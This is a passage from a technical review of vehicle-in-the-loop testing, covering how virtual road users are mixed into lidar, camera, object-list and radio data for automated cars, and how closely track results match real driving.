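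Engineers can show virtual road users to a camera by putting a screen in front of its lens. The screen is much dimmer than a sunlit road. It is also flat, so a stereo camera, which works out depth by comparing the images from two lenses, would measure the distance to the screen rather than to the virtual road users.

This equipment suits a roller bench. On a track it would have to be mounted ahead of the bumper, and the screen would block the camera's view of the real road. Track tests therefore usually add the virtual road users to the data after it leaves the sensor.

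### Altering lidar data

A lidar sends out laser beams and records how far each one travels before it is reflected. To add a virtual object, a test system has to alter the scan so that it contains the distances the lidar would have measured if the object had been there. *The sleepwalker framework* (Zofka, Essinger and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that did this for an automated car at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe. The system mixed virtual and real laser scans close to the sensor, and the car's own perception software processed the result.

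The simulator places a virtual lidar at the pose of the real one, gives it the same beam directions, and follows each beam until it meets a virtual object. The software then keeps the shorter of the two distances for each beam:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{real}},\ r_{\text{virtual}})$$

If a virtual pedestrian stands 20 m away in front of a real wall 40 m away, the range of each beam that meets the pedestrian becomes 20 m. This replaces the wall's hidden returns with the pedestrian's. If a real post 15 m away covers one of the pedestrian's arms, the range in that direction remains 15 m and the arm stays hidden.

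Keeping the shorter of the real and virtual distances for each lidar beam can go wrong in two ways. Some lidars record a distance of zero for a beam that never returns, such as one that goes into the sky. Zero is always the shorter distance, so the top of a virtual lorry would disappear against the sky unless the software treats such beams as infinitely long. Also, if the digital copy of the road puts the asphalt 5 cm too high, its virtual returns replace those of the real road.

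Zofka describes another rule that copies a virtual distance only where the beam meets an object that engineers have chosen beforehand, such as the pedestrian. This leaves measurements of the real road unchanged, but it doesn't check whether a real object is closer, so the pedestrian's arm would show through the post. Combining the two rules avoids both errors.

The virtual object also needs the right number of points. A lidar with beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 2° apart vertically places about seven beams across a pedestrian 20 m away and two or three from head to foot, whereas a three-dimensional model of a person may contain thousands of points. *LiDAR-EDIT* (2024), a method for editing recorded scans, lays a grid of the lidar's beam directions over the model and keeps one point for each occupied cell. It also places the object at the height of the nearest real ground point, so that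 a car on a slope doesn't float.

If several cars share their lidar data by radio, each one needs its own view of the same virtual object. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) gives each vehicle a virtual lidar and removes the background points that the object hides from that vehicle. The method can also delete a real object from a recording and fill the gap with simulated returns. Doing this on a track would be unsafe, because the test vehicle could drive into the object it no longer detects.

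Engineers can also replace the whole lidar scan. In one of Zofka's experiments, a car drove over open ground while its software received scans of a virtual car park, modelled on a real one in Karlsruhe. The car found its position by matching the virtual walls and pillars with a stored map. Its calculated path differed visibly from the one recorded by satellite positioning. A test with a virtual parked car but no walls would not have tested the software that finds the car's position.

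### Altering camera images

Camera images are harder to alter because a pixel records colour but no distance. Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-on-Wheels*, altered them live on a Polaris GEM e2, a two-seat electric car with a top speed of 40 km/h, at the University of Illinois. A computer in the car takes the camera's pose from the satellite and inertial units and calculates where in the image each point of the virtual object belongs:

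$$u = c_x + f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = c_y + f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

Here $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are the distances to the right of the camera, below it and ahead of it, $f$ is the focal length in pixels, and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image. Zofka calibrated the front camera of a shuttle bus, which has a focal length of about 1,770 pixels. In its image, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 20 m away is about 150 pixels tall.

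The simulator then colours the object. It works out the sunlight and the colour of the sky from the weather, the car's position and the time of day, and calculates how much light each point of the surface reflects towards the camera. To find the shadows, it renders the scene once from the sun and once from the camera. Any point that is visible from the camera but not from the sun is in shadow.

Shadows can determine whether the software detects an object at all. Zofka added virtual cars to recorded motorway images and ran an older kind of detector on them, which looks for typical patterns of light and dark. It missed a virtual car without a shadow but found the same car once there was a dark patch on the road beneath it. Smoothing the jagged edges of distant cars also helped. Zofka concluded that the images didn't have to be photorealistic, but this may hold only for that detector, because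 a neural network can respond to details that nobody thought to check.

To work out which object is in front, Shen and colleagues compare distances pixel by pixel, as in the lidar rule, and a stereo camera supplies the real distances. The error of a stereo camera grows with the square of the distance:

$$\delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{f\,b}\,\delta p$$

where $b$ is the distance between the lenses and $\delta p$ is the matching error in pixels. With lenses 12 cm apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of half a pixel, the distance is 10 cm out at 5 m and 1.7 m out at 20 m. A virtual pedestrian standing 1 m behind a real van could therefore appear in front of it.

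Without the distances to real objects, the software draws a virtual object over any real object at the same place in the camera image, even one that is nearer. This happened on the shuttle bus, where a virtual bus covered a real car that stood in front of it. The software in the small-scale car of Lambertenghi and colleagues, which mixes in virtual obstacles 50 times a second, also pastes them over the camera image without comparing distances. For the depth sensor, however, it keeps the shorter of the real and virtual distances.

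Zofka also traces errors to the car's own movement. The digital copy of the shuttle received the shuttle's position but not its roll and pitch, so when the shuttle rocked on uneven ground, the real scene shifted in the image but the virtual objects didn't. The shuttle's camera is 2.15 m above the road, so if the nose dips by 1°, a virtual pedestrian 20 m away appears to stand on road about 17 m away. Hard braking also dips the nose, so emergency braking tests need the pitch angle in every frame.

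Altering the camera images adds delay. On the Polaris, rendering took 43.5 ms per image when it ran alone on recorded data, and 98.4 ms when it shared a graphics processor with the driving software. In the shared setup, the whole path from camera to driving command took 455 ms. Rendering made the loop 23–28% longer; the 18–21% that Shen and colleagues report is its share of the total delay. Under one of the two driving systems, the Polaris cruised at 2 m/s, so it travelled 20 cm in 98 ms. At 50 km/h it would travel 1.4 m in that time.

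The team also replaced real obstacles with digital copies in the same places. The perception software's outlines of the real and digital obstacles overlapped by 84%, and the car stopped without a collision in both cases. However, the end points of the two drives differed by 1.09 m on average. The team suspects this was partly because the daylight changed while the real obstacles were being moved.

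### Waabi's trucks

Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, announced its own system for altering sensor data in July 2025, after using the method for more than two years. Urtasun (2025), the company's founder and chief executive, describes it in *The ultimate driving test for AI*. A real truck drives itself along a test track while a simulator on its onboard computer changes the lidar and camera data. The full driving software processes the altered data, so the test includes perception. The virtual road users react to the truck and to each other, and one situation follows another without a pause. Urtasun compared the method to "putting goggles on a self-driving vehicle" in FreightWaves' *Waabi introduces mixed reality testing system for autonomous truck safety*.

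The system uses a neural simulator, which produces sensor data with neural networks trained on recorded drives. The simulator on the Polaris instead calculates light on scanned or hand-made models. Urtasun puts the neural simulator's processing time at a few milliseconds. At 25 m/s a truck travels 13 cm in 5 ms, compared with 2.5 m in 100 ms, so such a short delay would remove one of the main obstacles to altering raw data at motorway speeds. But the simulator shares the truck's computer with the driving software, and sharing slowed the Polaris system considerably. Timing the driving software with the simulator on and off would show whether the truck has the same problem.

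Waabi also advertises a realism score of 99.7%, which refers to something else. Four months before the announcement, Urtasun explained the score in *Simulator realism* (2025). Waabi records a real truck's drive on a highway, rebuilds the scene in its simulator, Waabi World, and lets the same version of the driving software drive it again. Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* describes the start as a freeze-frame, cloned from the recording with all its sensor data. The simulation then runs for some tens of seconds, and Waabi compares the truck's two paths:

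$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

Comparing individual drives is a good choice because, as Urtasun points out, a simulator could produce the right number of hard brakes overall and still be wrong about each one. For example, the software might brake for imaginary pedestrians in simulation and for pieces of tyre on the real highway. This would show up in the score, because the simulated and real paths would separate.

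But the score measures pure simulation, in which the truck and its brakes are virtual too. It does not measure how closely altered lidar and camera data on a track match what the sensors would record if the objects were real. The onboard simulator also has to produce its output within milliseconds, so it may be less accurate than the version Waabi scored.

The remaining 0.3% is hard to judge because Urtasun does not say what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance driven, a truck that covers 600 m in 20 seconds would be 1.8 m off on average. An error that size hardly matters along the road, but sideways it is about half a lane. An average can also hide rare failures. If 199 drives out of 200 scored 99.9% and the last scored 60%, the average would still be 99.7%.

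Urtasun shows five examples, which score between 99.0% and 99.8%. All are ordinary highway manoeuvres, such as taking an exit or making room for merging traffic, whereas the track system is meant for testing emergencies. A better check of that system would be to repeat the Polaris test with the truck, by putting a real object on the track, replacing it with a virtual copy, and comparing how the truck drives in each case.

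### Writing to the object list

An object list describes road users without images. In Zofka's version, each entry contains an identifier, a position relative to the sensor, the speed along and across the road, a type, a size and a heading. One road user takes 57 bytes in a message format that Zofka's group uses, so ten road users sent 20 times a second take about 11 kilobytes per second. Uncompressed images from the shuttle's camera at the same rate take 138 megabytes per second, about 12,000 times as much.

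The object list has to enter the car's internal network. On many cars this is a CAN bus, on which every device receives every message. If the real radar and the simulator both send lists, the control computer receives two contradictory lists. Engineers therefore break the connection between the radar and the control computer and insert a small program or computer, which Zofka calls a proxy. It can pass on the real data, replace them with virtual data, or merge the two. The messages usually also need valid counters and checksums, or the control computer rejects them as faulty. When merging, the proxy also has to delete objects that would be hidden from view, such as a real car behind a virtual lorry.

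In *Mixed Test Environment-based Vehicle-in-the-loop Validation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) at Xi'an Jiaotong University combined a real car, its real sensors and a test site with virtual traffic. Their simulator saves computing power by sending the car finished perception results, in what they call the Unified Fusion Data Format, instead of rendering images or scans. Fusion is the step in which driving software combines the detections from all its sensors. The common format lets the simulator add a virtual cyclist to the real objects without imitating a camera, a radar and a lidar separately. But a run that starts from fused results can't reveal a fusion mistake, such as counting one cyclist twice because the camera and the lidar disagree about the distance by a metre.

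### Making perfect data imperfect

The simulator has exact positions, whereas a real sensor misses objects, measures distances inaccurately and reports objects that aren't there. A sensor error model adds these faults to the simulator's object list. Bock and colleagues did this in 2007 with a simulated radar. A typical model removes objects that are out of range or hidden, randomly drops some of the rest, adds errors to the remaining positions and speeds, delays the list, and occasionally inserts a false object.

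The usual way of adding errors is to draw a new random number for every scan, which makes the sensor look better than it is. For example, a distance error might be

$$\hat d = d + \beta + n$$

where $n$ changes with every scan and $\beta$ stays the same for seconds, perhaps because the sensor is slightly crooked. If $n$ is typically 0.5 m and the software averages 20 scans, only about 0.11 m of the error remains. A constant $\beta$ of 0.5 m doesn't shrink at all.

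The same applies to missed objects. If a model randomly drops a pedestrian from 10% of scans, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. A real detector that doesn't recognise someone carrying a large sheet of cardboard may miss that person in every scan. The average miss rate can be the same in both cases, but repeated misses of the same person are much more likely to cause a crash.

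Engineers can measure these errors by driving with the real sensor behind a car whose position they know from satellite positioning, as Son and colleagues did with the Kona. The resulting model describes the sensor in the conditions of those drives, so a model fitted on a dry afternoon is a poor guide to the sensor's errors in rain at night. The model should also include delay, as the late camera data on the Ford Mondeo near Graz showed.

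### Three entry points on one car

*An Augmented Reality-Based Proving Ground Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Platform* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a car in China that can receive virtual road users through its internal network, its camera and its lidar. For the network, the simulator produces an ideal object list and adds measurement noise typical of a real radar. For the camera, it places virtual objects in the real image and sends the result straight to the car's control computer. For the lidar, it finds free space in the real scan, places a virtual obstacle there, simulates the obstacle's returns, and deletes the real points behind it.

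The team carried a graphics workstation and a second computer in the boot and mounted two 1.6 kVA generators behind the car to power them, with a battery as backup. The camera path took about 100 ms to turn the real image into the altered one.

The team tested automatic emergency braking on a stationary virtual car. The real car approached at about 75 km/h on a dry, straight road, gave a warning, and braked smoothly to a stop before reaching the virtual car. The team describes the result as very similar to real road tests but gives no measurements from a real test for comparison. The result therefore shows that the loop worked at a realistic speed, but not how much earlier or later the car would have braked for a real target.

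The three paths also take different amounts of time. At 75 km/h the test car covers 2.1 m in 100 ms, so if the object list arrives almost at once and the camera image 100 ms later, a virtual car appears 2.1 m farther away in the image than in the list. The fusion software can correct for this only if each altered image keeps its original time stamp. If the image gets a new time stamp when it leaves the simulator, the software may treat one car as two.

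### Radio messages

A simulator can also broadcast a virtual car's position and speed by radio, as Mcity's did in 2017. This tests the antenna, the receiver, the software that reads the messages, and the planner's response.

Radio can also be used only to carry data. In Zofka's system, a roadside unit sends the virtual road users to a simulator in the car, which turns them into sensor data. The radio standard allows messages of up to 1,398 bytes, which leaves room for 23 virtual road users at 57 bytes each. In test drives with three to eight virtual road users, the messages were 500 to 1,100 bytes long, about twice the calculated size, because of how the software packed the data. At that rate, about ten road users would fill a message.

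Zofka also estimated how much of the radio channel the test uses. With ten virtual road users, it uses about 4% at 25 messages a second in each direction and about 18% at 100. These shares would roughly double with the message sizes measured on the test drives. The cars' ordinary messages use the same channel, so dense virtual traffic could delay messages whose timing matters.

### A pedestrian half hidden behind a real van

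Suppose a van is parked at the edge of the track, 18 m ahead of the test vehicle, and a virtual pedestrian steps out from behind it at 20 m. At first only half of the pedestrian should be visible.

A screen or a radar target simulator can't show this, because the van isn't part of the simulated signal. Engineers would have to make the van virtual as well.

Altered lidar data can in principle show a virtual pedestrian partly hidden by a real van, because beams that hit the van keep their shorter distance. The method of Liu, Xiang and colleagues deletes real points behind a virtual object, but the steps they describe don't remove virtual points behind a real one. Errors in the car's estimated heading also change how much of the pedestrian is visible. At a distance of about 20 m, an error of 0.5° moves the pedestrian 17 cm sideways while the van stays in place. If 25 cm of a 50 cm wide pedestrian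 should be visible, the car's software could then receive data showing 8 cm or 42 cm.

With camera images, the stereo camera has to distinguish 18 m from 20 m. Its error at this range is around 1.5 m by the estimate above, so parts of the pedestrian may flicker in front of the van. The detector might then react to a pedestrian who should still be hidden, and the car would pass a test it should fail.

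With an object list, the simulator needs the van's position, from a survey or the car's own sensors, to calculate that half of the pedestrian is visible. But it also has to determine whether a real detector would recognise a half-visible pedestrian, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Liu and colleagues used object data at Mcity in 2026, although the site can also supply altered camera images.

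A radio message can reach the car even when a van hides the pedestrian from its sensors. This early warning is realistic if the pedestrian carries a phone that broadcasts its position, but otherwise it makes the test too easy.

Shen and colleagues ran a similar case on the Polaris, with pedestrians crossing from behind a wall. A modular system, with separate detection, tracking and planning, collided in 96% of the runs. It had little time to react after the pedestrian appeared, and the wall's texture caused it to miss some detections. A test using an object list would not have revealed the missed detections. A person who drove the car while watching the altered video on a screen collided in only 8% of the runs, so the scenario was difficult but a collision was usually avoidable.

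### Software without an object list

An end-to-end system turns camera images directly into steering and braking, without producing a list of detected objects that engineers could add virtual road users to. Engineers have to alter the camera images instead, or show the virtual road users on a screen in front of the camera.

The second system on the Polaris was a neural network of this kind, trained on recordings of a person who braked for obstacles and pedestrians. It reached its goal faster than the modular system but hit 87.5% of the pedestrians who crossed in plain view, compared with 12.5% for the modular system. It tended to brake late, and Shen and colleagues suspect the cause was a difference in delay between training and driving. They note that checks on recorded data rarely showed the problem.

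However, altering the images also added to the delay, so the test set-up may have caused some of these collisions. One way to check is to drive the car towards a real obstacle with the images passing through the simulator unaltered, then repeat the drive with the simulator off. If the car brakes later with the simulator on, the set-up caused the difference.

The realism of virtual road users is also harder to check with end-to-end systems. Engineers can look up whether a modular system detected the virtual pedestrian and at what distance, whereas a single network gives them only the steering and braking. If the car slows down, it may be responding to the pedestrian or to a hard edge around the pasted image. Repeating the run with a virtual cardboard box that doesn't block the road, rendered in the same way, helps to distinguish these causes. If the car slows just as much for the box, it is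 probably reacting to the rendering.

### When the camera and the radar disagree

Most automated cars compare several sensors. If engineers alter only the camera images, a virtual car appears in the image but the radar receives no echo from its position. Because a real car nearly always returns a strong echo, the software may brake late, brake weakly or ignore the virtual car, though a cautious system might brake based on the camera alone. Either way, the run tests how the software handles a broken radar, and a failure would be weak evidence of how it handles a real car.

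When a virtual road user is added to the camera image, it is better to write a matching entry into the radar's object list than to switch the radar off, since the car would then drive with a set of sensors that it would never use on the road. The entry needs the right noise and the same time stamp as the image. The rules for hidden objects have to differ between the two sensors, because radar waves can travel under a car and return from the one in front of it. An object that the camera can't detect may therefore still belong on the radar's list.

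Waabi's announcement does not specify whether the simulator also changes radar data. Urtasun names lidar and cameras as the sensors whose data it changes, while Waabi's *Intelligence in motion* also lists radar among the truck's sensors. If the radar data stay unaltered, they would not show a virtual car that stops in front of the truck. An engineer could check this by placing a virtual and a real stationary car at the same distance in separate runs and comparing the confidence of the fused detections.

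## How closely the results match real driving

Engineers run a vehicle-in-the-loop test to find out what the car would do in the same encounter on a road. Papers often use "fidelity", "realism" and "reality gap" interchangeably when describing how closely a test matches real driving, but the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguishes them. Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the thing it represents. Realism is a looser resemblance to real sensor data, traffic or behaviour. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated or partly simulated result and the real one.

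A plain grey box can reproduce a recorded car's position and speed exactly but look unrealistic in a camera image. It is good enough for a test that writes virtual cars to the object list, but nearly useless for testing the camera software.

A reality gap can let a test vehicle pass on the track when it would fail on the road, which creates false confidence and leaves a dangerous fault in the car. It can also raise a false alarm by making the vehicle fail a test it would pass on the road, and engineers then lose time looking in the car for a fault that is in the simulator.

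### The argument from a real car to a valid verdict

The case for trusting a track run with virtual traffic has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The car's motion and controls are real.
2. The virtual road users look real enough to the software that receives them.
3. The virtual road users behave as people do.
4. Errors of place and time are too small to change a decision.
5. So the car passes or fails as it would in a real encounter.

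The reasoning holds if the pass mark is also the same in both cases and the road surface is like the track's. The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, because two errors can cancel out. For example, a delay that makes a virtual car seem 3 m too close could hide the effect of brakes that respond late. But the errors would probably not cancel out at another speed, so the cancellation is unreliable.

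Using a real car ensures only that the car's motion is realistic. The test's other assumptions depend on software, maps, clocks and models of people, so they can still be wrong.

### What real brakes and steering add

Drechsler and colleagues compared a real car with a simulated one in the same test. They drove their electric Smart towards a stationary virtual car in CARLA 12 times, at up to 40 km/h, then repeated the test 12 times in pure simulation with the same driving software. The simulated car model was fairly detailed and calculated the grip of each tyre separately. The table gives the typical spread (the standard deviation) between repeats.

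| Quantity | Pure simulation | Real Smart on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Position along the road during the run | 0.60 m | 0.35 m |
| Sideways position during the run | 0.03 m | 0.06 m |
| Speed during the run | 0.55 km/h | 0.73 km/h |
| Final stopping position | 0.01 m | 0.16 m |

The simulation was less repeatable than the real car along the road because its programs did not run in step. It was more repeatable at the final stop, where about 95% of the simulated car's stops fell within a band 4 cm wide, compared with 64 cm for the real car.

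The real car also braked less smoothly than the simulated one. About 15 seconds into the run, the Smart slowed more sharply than the software had requested, which raised its time to collision above the threshold. The software released the brakes, the car sped up slightly, and the software had to brake again. In the simulation, the braking force was exactly proportional to the pedal position, and the car stopped smoothly. An engineer could therefore have found the braking comfortable enough in simulation but not in the real car.

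The team then ran four situations adapted from Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-test programme, at 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h. The car met a stationary car, an adult walking ahead in its lane, a cyclist riding ahead in its lane, or a child running out from behind parked cars. For each quantity $r$, such as speed, the team calculated the deviation between the track run and the simulation as a percentage of the largest value $r_{\max}$ in any test:

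$$P = \frac{100\%}{r_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{\text{track}} - r_t^{\text{sim}}\right)^2}$$

$T$ is the number of moments compared. The deviation in the car's motion grew with speed in all four situations, probably because the car model left out effects that matter more at higher speeds. The deviation in the driving software's behaviour depended more on the situation. Behind the pedestrian, the Smart could not hold a steady 5 km/h, so it surged and braked repeatedly, and the software kept switching between braking levels. In the test with the child, the Smart drifted sideways until the virtual parked cars lay inside the strip of road the software monitored. The software braked for them, and the car then straightened and regained its speed. This early braking may not have changed the encounter with the child, but it produced the largest difference from the simulation.

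These percentages compare a track run with a simulation. Drechsler and colleagues left the comparison between a track run and real road driving to later work. A large deviation could mean that the simulation, the track set-up, or both were wrong. For example, if the Smart's add-on steering motor contributed to the sideways drift, a production car would drift less, and the track run would be the misleading one. The team proposed repeating the runs with the control computer inside the car, which would show how much of the variation comes from the wireless set-up.

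Real motion exposed a fault more clearly in a test by Cui and colleagues at Tongji University. Three real and three virtual cars crossed a junction using a method that lets cars agree on which goes first. The method had worked well in simulation, but on the track one car slowed more gently than its simulated counterpart because real cars' controls give more weight to comfort. Another car treated this as a danger and stopped in the middle of the junction. All six cars got through safely, but the team concluded that the method needed more work before use on real vehicles.

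The car's motion in these tests is real, but only for that car on that surface. A car that brakes at 9.81 m/s² on dry asphalt stops from 50 km/h in about 10 m. On a wet, worn road that allows only 5 m/s², it needs about 19 m. Test equipment also adds weight, and two generators hung behind the rear axle change how the car pitches when it brakes. Engineers can partly account for these differences by measuring the track's grip, wetting the surface and weighing the loaded car, but their conclusions still apply only to the conditions they tested.

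### Whether a virtual car passes for a real one

Audi and the Technical University of Munich tested this premise on people in 2007, before much driving software could take over the whole task. In the system Bock and colleagues built, the driver of a real car wore a semi-transparent head-mounted display. A laser tracker measured the position and direction of the driver's head. A computer in the boot used this and the car's position and orientation to work out the driver's viewpoint and draw virtual cars over the real road. At first it also drew virtual lane markings, so the team could check whether they lined up with the painted ones. A second computer ran a radar model and the assistance function under development. The team had measured the real radar's errors separately for cars, lorries and motorcycles.

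Test drivers then performed the same manoeuvres behind a real car and a virtual one. The real car carried an identical positioning unit and sent its position wirelessly, so the team could measure both kinds of drive the same way.

| Manoeuvre | Reaction to the virtual car, compared with the real one |
|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a stationary car | began at the same moment, with maximum braking in both |
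| Approaching and following a moving car | nearly the same braking distance, similar braking and following distance |
| A car cuts in suddenly | 0.84 s later on average, followed by harder braking |
| The car ahead speeds up | 0.8 s later |
| The car ahead changes lane | 3.8 s later |

In another test, the virtual car braked suddenly from 80 km/h. Drivers reacted after 0.95 seconds, close to published reaction times, but the team did not run a real version of the test.

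Bock and colleagues suggested several causes for the late reactions. In the cut-in runs, drivers faced direct sunlight, which washed out the display. Bumps shook the display relative to the drivers' eyes, so the virtual cars seemed to jump and drivers could not tell which lane they were in. The indicators were too small and dim. The virtual car ahead accelerated unusually quickly, which surprised the drivers, and tight curves gave them little reason to keep up. The team wanted to repeat the cut-in on a smoother road under cloud to find out whether the display explained the whole delay.

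The statistical evidence for the close matches is weaker than it looks. A t-test checks whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance would explain. Researchers normally look for a difference and accept a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. Bock and colleagues hoped to find no difference, so they raised that limit to 20%, which makes a real difference harder to miss. But with only a few drivers, the test can still miss one. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 0.1 seconds in the start of braking, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

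The drivers' results do not transfer directly to driving software, since software that reads an object list is not affected by glare or a shaking display. They are still relevant to any validation, because good agreement in straight-line driving did not predict good agreement when a car moved sideways. A team that had tested only the approach and the emergency stop would have wrongly concluded that virtual cars can substitute for real ones in general.

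The results also show that drivers can behave differently in real and virtual runs and still get the same test result. Most drivers braked or steered aside in response to the virtual cut-in, and they avoided the collision despite starting late. If the test had only required them to avoid a collision, the real and virtual runs would have had the same result. If it had required a minimum time to collision, many of the virtual runs might have failed, because a car at 80 km/h travels almost 19 m in 0.84 seconds.

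For software, the closest equivalent is the Korean study of a self-driving Kona behind a Sonata, *PG-Based Vehicle-In-the-Loop Simulation for System Development and Consistency Validation*. Son and colleagues compared what a real Mobileye camera had reported about the real Sonata with what their sensor model reported about the virtual copy. Their main measure divides the typical error by the range of the real data:

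$$\text{NRMSE} = \frac{100\%}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i^{\text{real}}-y_i^{\text{ViL}}\right)^2}$$

The error in distance and relative speed was about 2%. If the distance varied by 25 m during a drive, a 2% error would be half a metre. During hard braking, the largest relative speed differed from real driving by less than 2% on average.

This is encouraging, although the team had fitted the noise model to drives with the same two cars. A stronger check would use the model to predict a drive outside the fitted data. The Polaris tests in Illinois came nearer to that, because the car's own detector processed digital copies of real obstacles. (Waabi's 99.7% realism score does not bear on this premise, because it compares pure simulation with road drives.)

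Many track tests write finished detections to the car's object list, so they don't test whether the car would detect the object itself. They can still support the narrower conclusion that the car decides and brakes well enough given correct detections. That conclusion is misleading only if someone omits the condition and reports that the car would have avoided a child.

### Whether virtual road users behave like people

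A replayed recording cannot respond to the test vehicle, and a simulated driver may respond more politely than a real one. One solution is to connect a real person to the simulation. In *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*, a team at the Technical University of Berlin put a driverless shuttle bus on a test bench and a cyclist on a stationary bicycle nearby. The bus's front camera faced a screen showing a virtual figure of the cyclist, and motors at the wheels and steering simulated the resistance of a road. The cyclist faced another screen showing the bus, and the bicycle leaned by up to 7° as the rider steered. Sensors measured steering, leaning, braking and pedalling, and trackers on the cyclist's wrists captured hand signals.

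The bus started to follow the cyclist when the cyclist raised a hand above the head, and stopped when the cyclist raised a hand again. The cyclist rode a straight line with a stop in the middle, two and a quarter laps of a circle of 16.5 m radius, and a double lane change, all at about 4.5 km/h. The team ran each manoeuvre twice on the bench and twice on a proving ground with a real bicycle, for a total of 12 runs.

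The bus followed similar paths in both places when the cyclist rode at similar speeds. On the circle, a faster cyclist made the bus take a noticeably tighter path, because the bus steered towards the cyclist's current position rather than following the cyclist's route. A set-up mistake also made the cyclist's straight-line route shorter on the bench, so only the first part of each stretch was comparable. The team judged similarity from plots of the paths and gave no figure for the remaining difference. With two runs per manoeuvre in each place, any figure would have been rough.

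Testing at walking pace also understates the effect of delay. The virtual bicycle responded to the handlebars after 225 ms on average. The cyclist covers 28 cm in that time at 4.5 km/h, but would cover 1.25 m at 20 km/h, about the gap a driver might leave when overtaking. Changes in pedalling took well over a second to register, so a cyclist sprinting away from a junction would appear to the bus to hesitate.

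The bus could not fail these runs, because it only had to follow a cyclist and would still be doing so if it drove half a metre too far to the left. Similar paths are therefore weak evidence that a bus on the test bench would hit a swerving cyclist in the same cases as a bus on the road.

Putting a person in the loop may also make the results less realistic, because a cyclist who cannot be hurt may swerve later or brake less than one in front of a real bus. Researchers cannot check this by staging dangerous encounters on the road, but they can compare mild ones, such as how close a slow bus gets before cyclists start to give way. If riders on the bench accept smaller gaps than riders on the road in mild encounters, they will probably do so in dangerous ones too.

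### How large an error changes the verdict

An error of place or time matters only in relation to the margin by which the car passes or fails. Suppose a car's stopping place varies between runs as the Smart's did, with a standard deviation of 0.16 m and the usual bell-shaped distribution. The share of runs that end in contact then depends steeply on the average distance left at standstill:

| Average distance left | Runs that end in contact |
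|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.1% |
| 0.3 m | 3% |
| 0.2 m | 11% |
| 0.1 m | 27% |
| 0 m | 50% |

With half a metre to spare, the car almost never touches the other car, and a single run usually gives the right answer. With 10 cm to spare, three runs have a 39% chance of all passing and a 61% chance of including at least one contact, and neither result would mean that the test set-up was wrong.

Repeating the test reduces this kind of uncertainty but cannot remove a constant error. Suppose the set-up always makes the virtual car seem 0.3 m farther away than it is. A car that would really stop 0.2 m short on average will then overlap the virtual car by 0.1 m on average. The share of contacts will rise from 11% to 73%, and more runs will not correct it.

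Engineers can measure how sensitive a test result is to errors by adding them on purpose. They can shift the virtual car by 0.3 m, turn its reported heading by half a degree or add 50 ms of delay, and repeat the run. If the car still passes with all plausible errors applied in the unfavourable direction, the premise about place and time holds for that encounter. If one of these changes turns a pass into a failure, the test is inconclusive.

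The Kona's automatic brake came on at about the same moment on the track as in the original drives, which is a partial check on the match. The brake's threshold was a time to collision of 0.8 seconds, so at a closing speed of 5 m/s, an error of half a metre would have shifted that moment by 0.1 seconds. This is the closest any of these comparisons comes to comparing the car's decisions. But Son and colleagues had only one real drive as the reference for each set of five track runs, so they could not measure how much two real drives would have differed. The sudden stop was also severe enough to trigger the brake every time. A gentler stop that only just triggered the brake would have been a stricter test of the agreement.

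The team found similar agreement in the car's own motion. The typical error was about 1% in speed and about 3% in braking and acceleration. Sideways acceleration in bends was off by about 5% in one drive and just under 4% in the other. For the first drive, the five errors in requested steering are identical to the five errors in requested acceleration, so one set is probably a copying mistake. This would not affect the figures for the measured motion.

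Research has neglected localisation. None of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues classified treats it as the part of the reality gap to measure or reduce, though seven include the car's position among their more specific research targets. This is surprising, because in vehicle-in-the-loop testing a heading error of half a degree can put a distant virtual car over the lane line. Teams with centimetre-accurate receivers may consider the problem solved, which would be reasonable on an open track but less so where the software has to find its position from its own sensors.

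### Similar trajectories and the same verdict

The broadest comparison with real driving comes from Tongji's VP-AutoTest platform. Cui and colleagues first ran five situations with only real cars, with the test vehicle driving itself and people driving the others. They then recreated each situation with a mixture of real and virtual elements and compared the recorded positions, speeds and accelerations.

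Before comparing, they processed the recordings in two ways. The first is dynamic time warping, which matches each moment of one recording with the most similar moment of the other and stretches or squeezes time to do so. The second is principal component analysis, which combines many related measurements into a few new quantities that capture most of the variation. Five measures then compare the results:

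| Situation | Correlation | Frequency similarity | Typical error | Pattern mismatch | Theil coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.247 | 0.143 | 0.059 |
| Lane change | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.393 | 0.269 | 0.092 |
| Left turn across traffic | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.378 | 0.065 | 0.075 |
| Roundabout | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.431 | 0.056 | 0.101 |
| Junction without signals | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.445 | 0.036 | 0.087 |

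Correlation and frequency similarity are best at 1, and the other measures are best at 0. The typical error is a root-mean-square difference. The Theil coefficient scales that difference by the magnitude of the values, so different situations can be compared. The pattern mismatch, a form of entropy, measures how differently the two recordings fluctuate.

The processing makes the agreement look better than a passenger would judge it. Time warping can hide a half-second delay in braking, because it matches the late braking with the earlier braking. At 10 m/s, a car travels 5 m in that time. The Korean team's method was stricter, since it only shifted each recording as a whole until both reached a set value at the same moment. The principal components combine the movements of all the vehicles, which can obscure a one-metre error by the test vehicle. Because the components also mix positions,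 speeds and accelerations, a typical error of 0.445 does not mean 44.5 cm.

Correlation has a weakness of its own. It measures whether two series rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

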